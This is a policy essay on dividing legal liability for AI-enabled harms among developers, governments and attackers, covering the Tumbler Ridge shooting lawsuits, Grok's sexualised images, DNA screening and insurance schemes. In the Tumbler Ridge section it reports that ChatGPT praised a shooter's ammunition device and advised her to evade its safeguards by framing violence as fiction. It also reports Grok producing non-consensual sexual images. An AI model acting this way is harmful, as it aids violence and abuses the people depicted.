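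Britain risks repeating the first mistake with AI companies by giving advice it cannot enforce, as the NHS did with its alerts. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help the industry develop better practices, but the institute is not seeking to make them compulsory. Good advice may be the best that a research body can offer, but if developers ignore it, the government will have no power to make them follow it.

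### Helping the defenders

Developers have begun giving defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. Anthropic gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, beginning with members of its defensive programme, Project Glasswing. OpenAI started a rival programme, Daybreak, with more than 20 partners, according to Awesome Agents Weekly's *AI builds its first zero-day, agents self-replicate, o3 lands*.

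Early access can help even hospitals that aren't partners, because a Windows patch protects everyone who installs it. But many NHS trusts still hadn't installed Microsoft's patch when WannaCry struck two months after its release. The head start of up to 30 days in the US government's voluntary framework would have helped them even less. A developer that wants credit for helping hospitals should give them enough time to act, and perhaps pay for some of the work.

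Whether such help lowers the developer's share depends on the harm it could have prevented. In the hospital example, the developer's Shapley share of the $100 million loss is $60 million. Suppose the developer had warned the ministry that its model could exploit the weakness, and had offered to help with the repair. If the ministry had accepted, the loss would have fallen to $40 million, all of it due to the missing safeguard, and the developer would have paid it. If the ministry had refused, a court could reasonably make it pay for the $60 million of damage that its repair would have prevented, leaving the developer to pay the same $40 million.

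The warning can therefore reduce the developer's share by up to $20 million if an attack happens, but no further, because only the $5 million safeguard would have prevented the other $40 million of damage. A developer also deserves less credit if it sells the defence as a product. Few warnings about AI have been as useful as Microsoft's repair, which was free for Windows 7 users and fixed the exact flaw that WannaCry used.

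## Who answers when a person uses AI to hurt others?

The hospital example set the attackers aside. In a real case they may be dead, anonymous or unable to pay. Victims then turn to the company whose model the attackers used and to the public bodies that might have intervened. Both may answer that they hurt nobody and only failed to stop someone who did.

### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

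In the past, judges often held that a deliberate crime relieved anyone whose earlier carelessness had contributed to the harm of liability. In *Watson v Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co* (1910), a railway tank car derailed and petrol ran into the streets of Louisville. A man struck a match, and the vapour exploded. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had merely been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no reason to expect a crime.

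That reasoning fails when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because the main reason to lock a door is to keep thieves out. Most American courts now take a similar view of foreseeable crimes.

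What the defendant knew still matters. In 1976 vandals set fire to a disused cinema in Dunfermline, Scotland, that the retailer Littlewoods had recently bought, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords cleared Littlewoods in 1987, partly because nobody had told the company about earlier attempts to start fires there. A developer could make the same defence if it had no sign of an attack, but not if it had read the attacker's messages.

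### The duty to warn

Reading the messages doesn't automatically create a duty to act on them, because bystanders ordinarily have no duty to rescue. The best-known exception comes from California. In August 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient, but they let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October he killed her.

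In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who realise, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, such as by warning the victim or telling the police. The duty arose from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police had no such relationship with the killer or the victim, so the court cleared them. The university, a public body, claimed immunity for discretionary decisions, but the court held that this immunity covered basic policy decisions, not a therapist's failure to warn.

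Four years later, in *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), the same court limited the duty. The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone because the threat did not identify a victim.

Police can have a duty to warn too. In the 1998 *Jane Doe* case, an Ontario court held the Toronto police liable to a woman attacked by a serial rapist. The police had known he was breaking into apartments like hers in her neighbourhood and had chosen not to warn the women who lived there.

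A chatbot company is not a therapist, even if users confide in its product. The case for giving it a duty like a therapist's is strongest when its staff have read a user's messages and discussed whether the user is dangerous. Under *Thompson*, claimants may also need to show that the messages pointed to particular victims, such as the pupils of one school.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

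On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to a Canadian minister, the company said that its software had detected the account in June 2025, and that people then reviewed whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold, so it told nobody. A lawsuit reported by Michigan Public (2026) alleges that the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI has admitted that she evaded the ban by opening a second account.

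The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had looked at the account and that some wanted to call the police, but managers decided against it. Edelson, the law firm representing some of the families, repeats this report in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. If the report is right, some of OpenAI's own reviewers saw the danger before the attack, so the criticism is not based only on hindsight.

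OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported. The company also told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the rules it has since adopted. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but claimants can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

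### The lawsuits in California

The families' lawyers filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, according to Edelson (2026). The claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability and aiding and abetting. Survivors and witnesses announced 30 more suits in early September, after mediation failed. Eby said OpenAI had walked away from the talks, while its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would "continue to engage in good faith", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

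British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which polices the town, and that the company's leaders refused. It also alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its protections were inadequate. Attorney General Niki Sharma said the province was suing in the United States because OpenAI had made the decision there. Any money from the suit would go to the town, partly to replace the school.

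OpenAI has so far argued mainly about where the cases should be heard. In its motions to dismiss the families' lawsuits, the company says they belong in British Columbia's courts because the shooting involves the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also says the witnesses and records are there. These are reasonable grounds for moving a trial, but at that trial OpenAI could also blame the institutions it lists.

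OpenAI may later deny that it had a duty to warn, as Law360 reported it did in the Florida State University case. A victim's widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI also said in the Florida case that it could not have known what the shooter planned. It would find that harder to argue about Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account.

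The defendants in the California cases are OpenAI and Altman, not any public body. That matters less to the families than to the province because of how British Columbia's Negligence Act divides liability. Each wrongdoer is liable to a blameless claimant for the full loss, but owes only its own share to a claimant who was partly at fault. If that law applied, OpenAI might owe the families their full damages even if the police had also been careless, while any fault of the province would reduce its own award. The province could also have to answer for the RCMP's mistakes, because its Police Act makes it liable for wrongs committed by officers who police the province.

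No court has ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent. Much of what people say about the case is still an allegation:

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Some staff wanted to call the police | Wall Street Journal | Reported by a newspaper |
| Reviewers formally recommended a referral and leaders refused | British Columbia's lawsuit | Alleged |
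| ChatGPT helped the shooter improve a device for ammunition | Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources | Reported by a magazine |
| A call to the police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia's lawsuit | Alleged |

The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs may settle some of this. On 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of them secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). British Columbia had opposed OpenAI's request.

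Two articles in Mother Jones had already described some of the conversations. According to the magazine, ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute". It also reportedly advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The first article shocked Sharma, although The Canadian Press noted in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) that the article did not describe its sources.

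If those reports are accurate, the families have a stronger claim than failure to warn. OpenAI's product would have helped the attacker prepare, so the families would not need to show that the company had a therapist's duty to protect strangers. They would still have to show that the help made a difference to what happened at the school.

### Should the province examine itself?

Public bodies had also received warnings. Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's deputy commissioner in British Columbia, told reporters in February that officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns. They had taken the shooter for assessment under the Mental Health Act more than once. About two years before the attack, police seized guns from the home but returned them after the lawful owner asked. McDonald said police had never seized the main gun used at the school, so returning the others may not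 have contributed to the deaths there.

Documents released later described the shooter as "obsessed" with guns (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*), but that description doesn't establish what a particular officer or doctor knew, or whether they made a mistake. The police investigation was still active in July (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*).

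That month Anna Lilly, a communications professional and the parent of two neurodivergent children, accused the province of "scapegoating" OpenAI. In Daily Hive's *Before suing OpenAI, B.C. Government needs to look in the mirror*, Lilly described years of struggling to get help from the youth mental-health system. Lilly asked whether the shooter had received timely care and whether anyone could have intervened earlier, and called for an independent public inquiry. A coroner's inquest will examine the shooting, including mental-health support in rural areas, but its jury can only make recommendations and can't find anyone legally responsible. The public safety minister said the province would decide whether to hold a public inquiry after the inquest and the police investigation.

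The province can rightly reply that its police could not act on messages that only OpenAI had seen, and that bad mental-health care would not make OpenAI's silence more acceptable. The second reply relies on Zimmerman's point about blame, which also means that OpenAI's silence would not excuse bad care, so the lawsuit cannot replace an inquiry.

The lawsuit also gives the province a reason to delay an inquiry, because findings of fault with the police or health services would give OpenAI evidence for reducing the province's damages. The people suing on the government's behalf should not also decide whether to investigate it, so the legislature would be a better body to order the inquiry. The lawsuit is still useful, because a court in California can make OpenAI hand over records that a Canadian inquiry might struggle to get.

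### Would a phone call have prevented the attack?

The claimants have to show what the police would have done if called in June 2025, just as the night watchman's widow in *Barnett* had to show what treatment would have achieved. Officers could have visited the home, asked a judge for a warrant to search for guns, or taken the shooter for another assessment, but they had done similar things before and the attack still happened. The effects of one visit might also have faded in the eight months before the attack.

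To win, the province has to argue that its police and doctors would have used the warning well. OpenAI can point to their earlier contacts with the shooter as evidence that they would not have. The worse the public services were, the weaker the province's case on causation, even though their failings don't make OpenAI's decision any better. The families face the same difficulty through no fault of their own.

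A call might have helped more than the earlier visits because it would have given the police new information. Officers who had returned guns to the home might have reconsidered if they had known that someone living there was discussing gun violence with a chatbot. Whether the police would have known who she was depends on what account details OpenAI held.

### When should a company call the police?

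OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before the company reported a user to the police. A company has good reasons not to report every violent message. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's 100 million users is planning an attack, and the software detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the alerts would be correct. If the company reported them all, the police would visit the homes of many harmless people, including novelists and unhappy teenagers.

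Even so, "imminent" is probably too strict a standard. Suppose a needless police visit does $20,000 of harm, an attack does $80 million, and a visit prevents one planned attack in four. By Learned Hand's formula, a company should call the police when the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. These figures are invented, and visits would prevent fewer attacks if the police had 10,000 alerts to deal with. But people often plan attacks months ahead, and a warning sent only once the danger is imminent may come too late. False alarms are also much less of a problem once several reviewers have read an account and argued about whether to call the police.

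Legislators could have set the threshold for calling the police instead of leaving it to OpenAI. Bills on AI and on online harms died when Canada's Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, though neither clearly required companies to call the police. The United States already requires online services to report sexual images of children once they know about them, but does not require them to search. The same rule for threats would give companies a reason not to look for them. A better law would require large chatbot companies to monitor for serious threats. It would also specify when they must report those threats and protect companies that report in good faith.

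Courts will have to settle many similar questions if legislators do not. NPR had counted more than 30 cases against AI companies before the September suits over Tumbler Ridge, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Those cases concerned suicides, shootings and other harms that chatbot users suffered or caused.

### The Grok images

Unlike a gun, which a shooter has to find and use, an AI model can produce a harmful image by itself. From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

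The users chose to ask for these images, but that does little to excuse Grok's developer, xAI. xAI also owned X, so it was both developer and deployer and could refuse such requests for everyone at once. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI could have made this change before the images spread.

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, made it a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. But ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026, more than seven months later and after the worst of the scandal. Parliament had already decided that this conduct should be a crime, so ministers did not need to wait for a new technology or more evidence.

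The delay probably made less difference than xAI's decisions. Sharing intimate images without consent and making sexual images of children were already crimes. Many of Grok's users were anonymous or abroad, so the new offence would have done little to deter them. The media regulator, Ofcom, also had powers over X and opened an investigation on 12 January. The government deserves blame for leaving some victims without the protection that Parliament had approved, but its share of the total harm is probably small.

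### Two barriers against biological weapons

An attacker who wanted to make a dangerous virus might need technical help, which an AI model could give, and custom-made DNA from a supplier. Developers can train models to refuse such requests and can add filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic introduced stronger filters with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. DNA suppliers can check their customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, and governments can require them to do so.

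If the developer's filters and state-required screening each stopped 90% of attempts and worked independently, only 1% would get past both. Removing either would let through ten times as many. Suppose an attack succeeded because the developer had left out its filters and the state had not required screening, though either barrier would have stopped it. Neither failure would have caused harm alone, so the Shapley formula assigns the developer and the state half of the loss each. This leaves out the attacker, and also the supplier, which could have screened the order voluntarily.

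DNA screening has had serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus as a test, and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the software's makers improved it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A model without safeguards could also help someone get past the screening, so model safeguards and DNA screening are not fully independent barriers.

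The US government weakened its DNA screening policy while AI models were improving. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, while Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

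A government that leaves screening voluntary can't fairly put all the blame on the developer after an attack. Screening is also one of the few barriers that still works when someone has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. But a developer can't rely on screening, because an attacker may find a supplier in a country that doesn't require it.

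## Which payment scheme would keep both sides careful?

A rule about who pays for a harm also affects how careful each side is beforehand. The US government and the leading AI developers argued about such a rule in September and October 2026, but they were often talking about different kinds of legal protection.

### What the companies asked for

The argument began with Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies.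 Amodei wrote that companies would need government support for the second step because some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

The main obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. FedScoop reported the essay's request to the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senator Josh Hawley called this an antitrust exemption. It would let rival companies discuss safety without being accused of collusion, but it would not stop the hospital patients from suing a developer whose model the attackers had used.

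Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless told Congress that the companies wanted a "blank check on liability". The essay had not asked for one, but Bessent's reasons for refusing deserve an answer. An Anthropic safety researcher had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. Pringle reported that Bessent thought a company whose own staff give such warnings should not also escape responsibility for the results. Bessent added that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Each company can slow down on its own, but Amodei wanted help with an agreement among all of them.

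OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's plan and told Fortune that governments should put guardrails around AI. President Trump rejected the idea, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace overall. All five aim to prevent harm, and none determines who would compensate victims.

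On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face consequences. By mid-November it was advising agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo with the same aim. A regulator that promises not to punish companies for reporting gets information it would otherwise lack. Victims lose little from this promise as long as they can still sue.

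### The Illinois bill

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms". Quartz lists these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion of property damage, or someone's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have qualified if it published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said this approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, according to PPC Land.

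The threshold would have created a strange incentive, because a developer whose carelessness destroyed $900 million of property could have owed all of it, while one that destroyed $1.1 billion could have owed nothing. The bill also required less of developers than courts do, because a company can publish a report and still be careless.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In May the legislature instead passed SB 315, the law on outside audits, with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

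### Is liability enough without regulation?

*Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Hawley took a similar position at a 2023 Senate hearing. He said that agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate, whereas anyone harmed by AI could sue a company.

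The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a witness at that hearing, replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that the existing laws had gaps. In September 2026, Marcus pointed out in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that aviation has, and needs, both regulation and liability. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, medicines and finance. By then Hawley supported regulation as well.

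The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about a danger than officials do, and that it costs less to run because courts act only after a harm. Regulation has an advantage when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Developers of advanced AI know far more than officials, which favors liability. But the worst harms could exceed developers' assets, and victims may never trace an attack to a model, which both favor regulation.

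The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would put regulation first. The case for this order is that a regulator can require a safeguard before release, while a court can only award damages for its absence after harm occurs, which is too late for an irreversible disaster. A regulator can also hire specialists to decide what counts as a reasonable precaution, instead of leaving that to a jury. Its rules also make negligence easier to prove. The main weakness is that the regulator depends on developers for much of its information, and may write rules that soon go out of date.

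Relying on liability would itself take new legislation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reported. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. If the administration wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, it should support bills like these.

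### Losses too large to pay

Even a perfect liability law gives a developer too little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would remove the risk, preventing an average of $500 million of damage a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguard would save it an average of only $100 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because the threat of damages beyond its assets has no effect on it.

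A $50 billion loss is a reasonable assumption. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer's shares might be worth far more than $50 billion before such an event, but they could lose most of their value just when victims needed the money.

If people expect the state to pay, this creates a second problem, moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Lenders who think the government will rescue developers have less reason to charge reckless ones more. If the developer expected the government to cover half of its $10 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $50 million a year to it. Hospitals might also neglect their defences if they expected the treasury to compensate patients after an attack.

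Refusing in advance to help, as Bessent did, doesn't solve this problem, because people may not believe the refusal. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit and without proof of fault. The 2011 disaster cost far more than the company could pay, but the company was hard to close because it supplied Tokyo's electricity. The government financed the compensation and took control of the company in 2012. A developer whose models ran hospitals and banks might be just as hard to close. If the state will probably pay anyway, it is better off charging developers for that protection beforehand than providing it free.

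### Five schemes compared

The main proposals differ in who pays first and in how strongly they encourage care:

| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays next | Effect on the developer's care | Effect on the government's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Victims, until they prove carelessness | The developer, up to its assets | Weak for losses it could not pay | Little, if the state is immune |
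| Strict liability with punitive damages | The developer or its insurer | Victims bear the rest | Strong if smaller accidents come first | Little |
| Capped strict liability with compulsory insurance | The insurer | Other developers, then the state | Depends on how well premiums follow risk | Some, because the state covers the largest losses |
| Protection in return for audits | Victims | The developer, if it was reckless | As good as the audit | Some, if officials supervise the auditors |
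| No-fault fund | The fund | Whoever tops it up | Weak if every developer pays the same rate | Little, unless the state also contributes |

Negligence law already applies in most places, but it rewards developers for taking reasonable care only if victims can prove that others did not. In 2022, the European Commission proposed making this easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A study for the European Parliament later called for strict liability for high-risk systems instead, and some members of Parliament still want to revive AI liability rules. Easier proof would make developers more careful about harms they can afford to pay for, but it wouldn't enable them to pay for a catastrophe.

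### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers strictly liable. When a model caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. The developer would therefore pay for the larger risk while it still had money, which it might not after a catastrophe.

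The sum follows from the chances of the two events:

Punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × the part the developer could not pay) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose the developer's model also has a 20% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident in the same way. The developer could not pay $40 billion of the possible $50 billion loss, which at a 1% chance per year is an expected $400 million a year. Dividing that by the 20% chance of a smaller accident gives punitive damages of $2 billion for each one. The developer's expected payments rise from $140 million a year to $540 million, which equals the full expected harm. The $200 million safeguard is then worth buying.

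The method fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, just after an accident had made it seem more likely. The students who judged the Duluth drawbridge show how unreliable such estimates can be.

American law raises two further obstacles. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil wants to remove. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is ten times the compensation. Legislators could instead make the $2 billion a fine, which would also avoid giving the victims of a small accident a windfall.

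### The nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a scheme modeled on nuclear power. A developer would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, because they would lose money if they didn't. Compulsory insurance would also counter the tendency for the developer that most underestimates the danger to be the most likely to go ahead.

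The United States has used layers of this kind since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors, plus 5% for legal costs, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, but it has not set money aside. The Act runs until the end of 2065.

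Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and no accident has yet needed the second layer. The second layer may also have made operators more careful, because each can lose money when another makes a mistake. Within months of Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the subject of the book *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers sharing a pool would have the same reason to inspect one another, but they might need an antitrust waiver like Amodei's to do so.

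Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the risk of losses above it. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued this benefit at only about $600,000 per reactor a year, but any such estimate depends on the chance of an accident with losses above the cap, which America has never had. Fukushima cost many times more than the American layers of coverage would pay.

Insurers know much less about AI than about reactors. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. There are also far fewer leading developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more. And one flaw could cause losses at thousands of customers at once.

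Trout's version also makes the developer exclusively liable, as many countries do with nuclear operators. This helps victims because they know whom to claim from. But in the hospital attack, this rule would let the health ministry ignore its warning without paying anything. A better rule would let patients claim everything from the developer's insurer, which could then recover the ministry's share. That would require the state to waive its immunity for such claims.

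### Protection in return for audits

Dean Ball, who later worked at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to set standards for AI developers and inspect them. Developers that joined and passed inspection would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations. The proposal would give careful developers certainty, and private bodies might update their standards faster than a legislature would.

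A developer that chooses and pays its own inspector will prefer a lenient one. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For some factories, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Any AI audit that affects liability should follow the same rules.

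Legislators may not need to offer developers protection from liability to get audits, since Illinois made audits compulsory. In December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is voluntary, so a company could abandon it, but it weakens the argument that developers will accept audits only in return for protection. Protecting developers would also leave victims of misuse unpaid unless a fund paid them instead.

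### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims quickly, without requiring them to prove who was careless. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries this way since 1974 and has largely abolished lawsuits over them. The American vaccine fund and the oil-spill funds still allow some claims against companies.

The effect on safety depends on how the fund raises its money. If every developer pays 1% of its revenue, a careful company pays at the same rate as a careless one. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that no-fault insurance laws increased traffic deaths in American states, although other researchers found no such effect. The AI fund could instead charge companies with more incidents a higher rate, just as American unemployment insurance charges more to employers that have laid off more workers. But this would give developers a reason to hide incidents, so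 the penalty for hiding one would have to be much larger than the extra charge.

### A $50 billion loss in layers

The schemes work better in combination. Suppose an AI attack causes the $50 billion loss, and the law requires developers to carry $2 billion of insurance. The developer then pays its whole $10 billion, ten other developers pay $1.5 billion each into a pool, and the state pays the rest:

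| Layer | Payment | Total paid so far | Average cost a year at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Developer | $10 billion | $12 billion | $100 million |
| Industry pool | $15 billion | $27 billion | $150 million |
| State | $23 billion | $50 billion | $230 million |

The victims receive full compensation, but the developer still has too little reason to be careful. It pays a fair insurance premium of $20 million a year and risks losing its own assets, which adds an average loss of $100 million. These total $120 million, less than the $200 million the safeguard costs.

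The missing incentive has to come from the upper layers. If the state charged a fair fee of $230 million a year for its layer and waived it for developers with the safeguard, going without the safeguard would cost a developer $350 million a year. Any annual fee above $80 million would be enough of an incentive. The other developers also stand to lose $150 million a year on average through the pool, so they have good reason to demand the safeguard.

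Governments have backed terrorism insurance both with and without an upfront charge. Insurers withdrew from that market after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the US government agreed the next year to share large losses. It charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policyholders. Britain's scheme, created after IRA bombings in London, collects premiums and pays the Treasury for its guarantee. The British approach suits AI better because a charge after the event comes too late to influence a developer that has gone bankrupt.

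The hard part is setting the fee. If officials believed the risk was 0.1% instead of 1%, they would charge $23 million and the developer would skip the safeguard. In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict the others' estimates, and would earn more for an estimate that was more common than the group had predicted. The method is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the true answer. It might still fail if the developers coordinated their answers, since they all want low fees.

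No fee works for a catastrophe that would destroy the government along with everyone else, or leave nobody to compensate. Prevention is the only way to deal with those risks, which is the best reason for putting regulation first.

### What would make governments careful?

The state's $23 billion layer may not encourage officials to prepare, because future taxpayers would pay for it and the officials who neglected a repair may have left office before the attack. Voters have also rewarded American presidents for disaster relief but not for preparation. A scheme therefore has to make neglect visible or costly before the disaster.

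One way to keep a government careful is to write specific duties into law, which judges can enforce without awarding damages. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court in London ruled that the British government's climate plans did not meet the requirements of the Climate Change Act, and ministers had to produce new ones. A law that gave the health ministry 90 days to repair a serious weakness would work similarly, and the ministry could no longer argue that the timing was up to its discretion. A duty to "promote resilience" would achieve little, because no judge could tell when a minister had broken it.

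Published tests put pressure on officials even when nobody sues. In the early 2000s, England published grades for its ambulance services and threatened to dismiss the managers of failing ones, while Wales and Scotland set targets without public rankings. Gwyn Bevan and Richard Hamblin found that response times improved much more in England, but some English services had altered their records to meet the eight-minute target. Readiness tests for AI attacks would therefore need outside inspectors who arrive unannounced, disconnect a hospital's main system and time how long the staff take to restore the records. Inspectors should publish the grade at once but withhold the details of any weakness until the hospital has repaired it, because attackers could use them.

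Automatic payments add a financial incentive to be careful. With a 10% chance of attack, the $3 million repair saves the ministry money only if skipping it would cost the ministry more than $30 million after an attack. A law that made the ministry pay its $40 million Shapley share would be enough, if officials expected to pay it. The money should not come from hospital budgets, because that would worsen patients' care.

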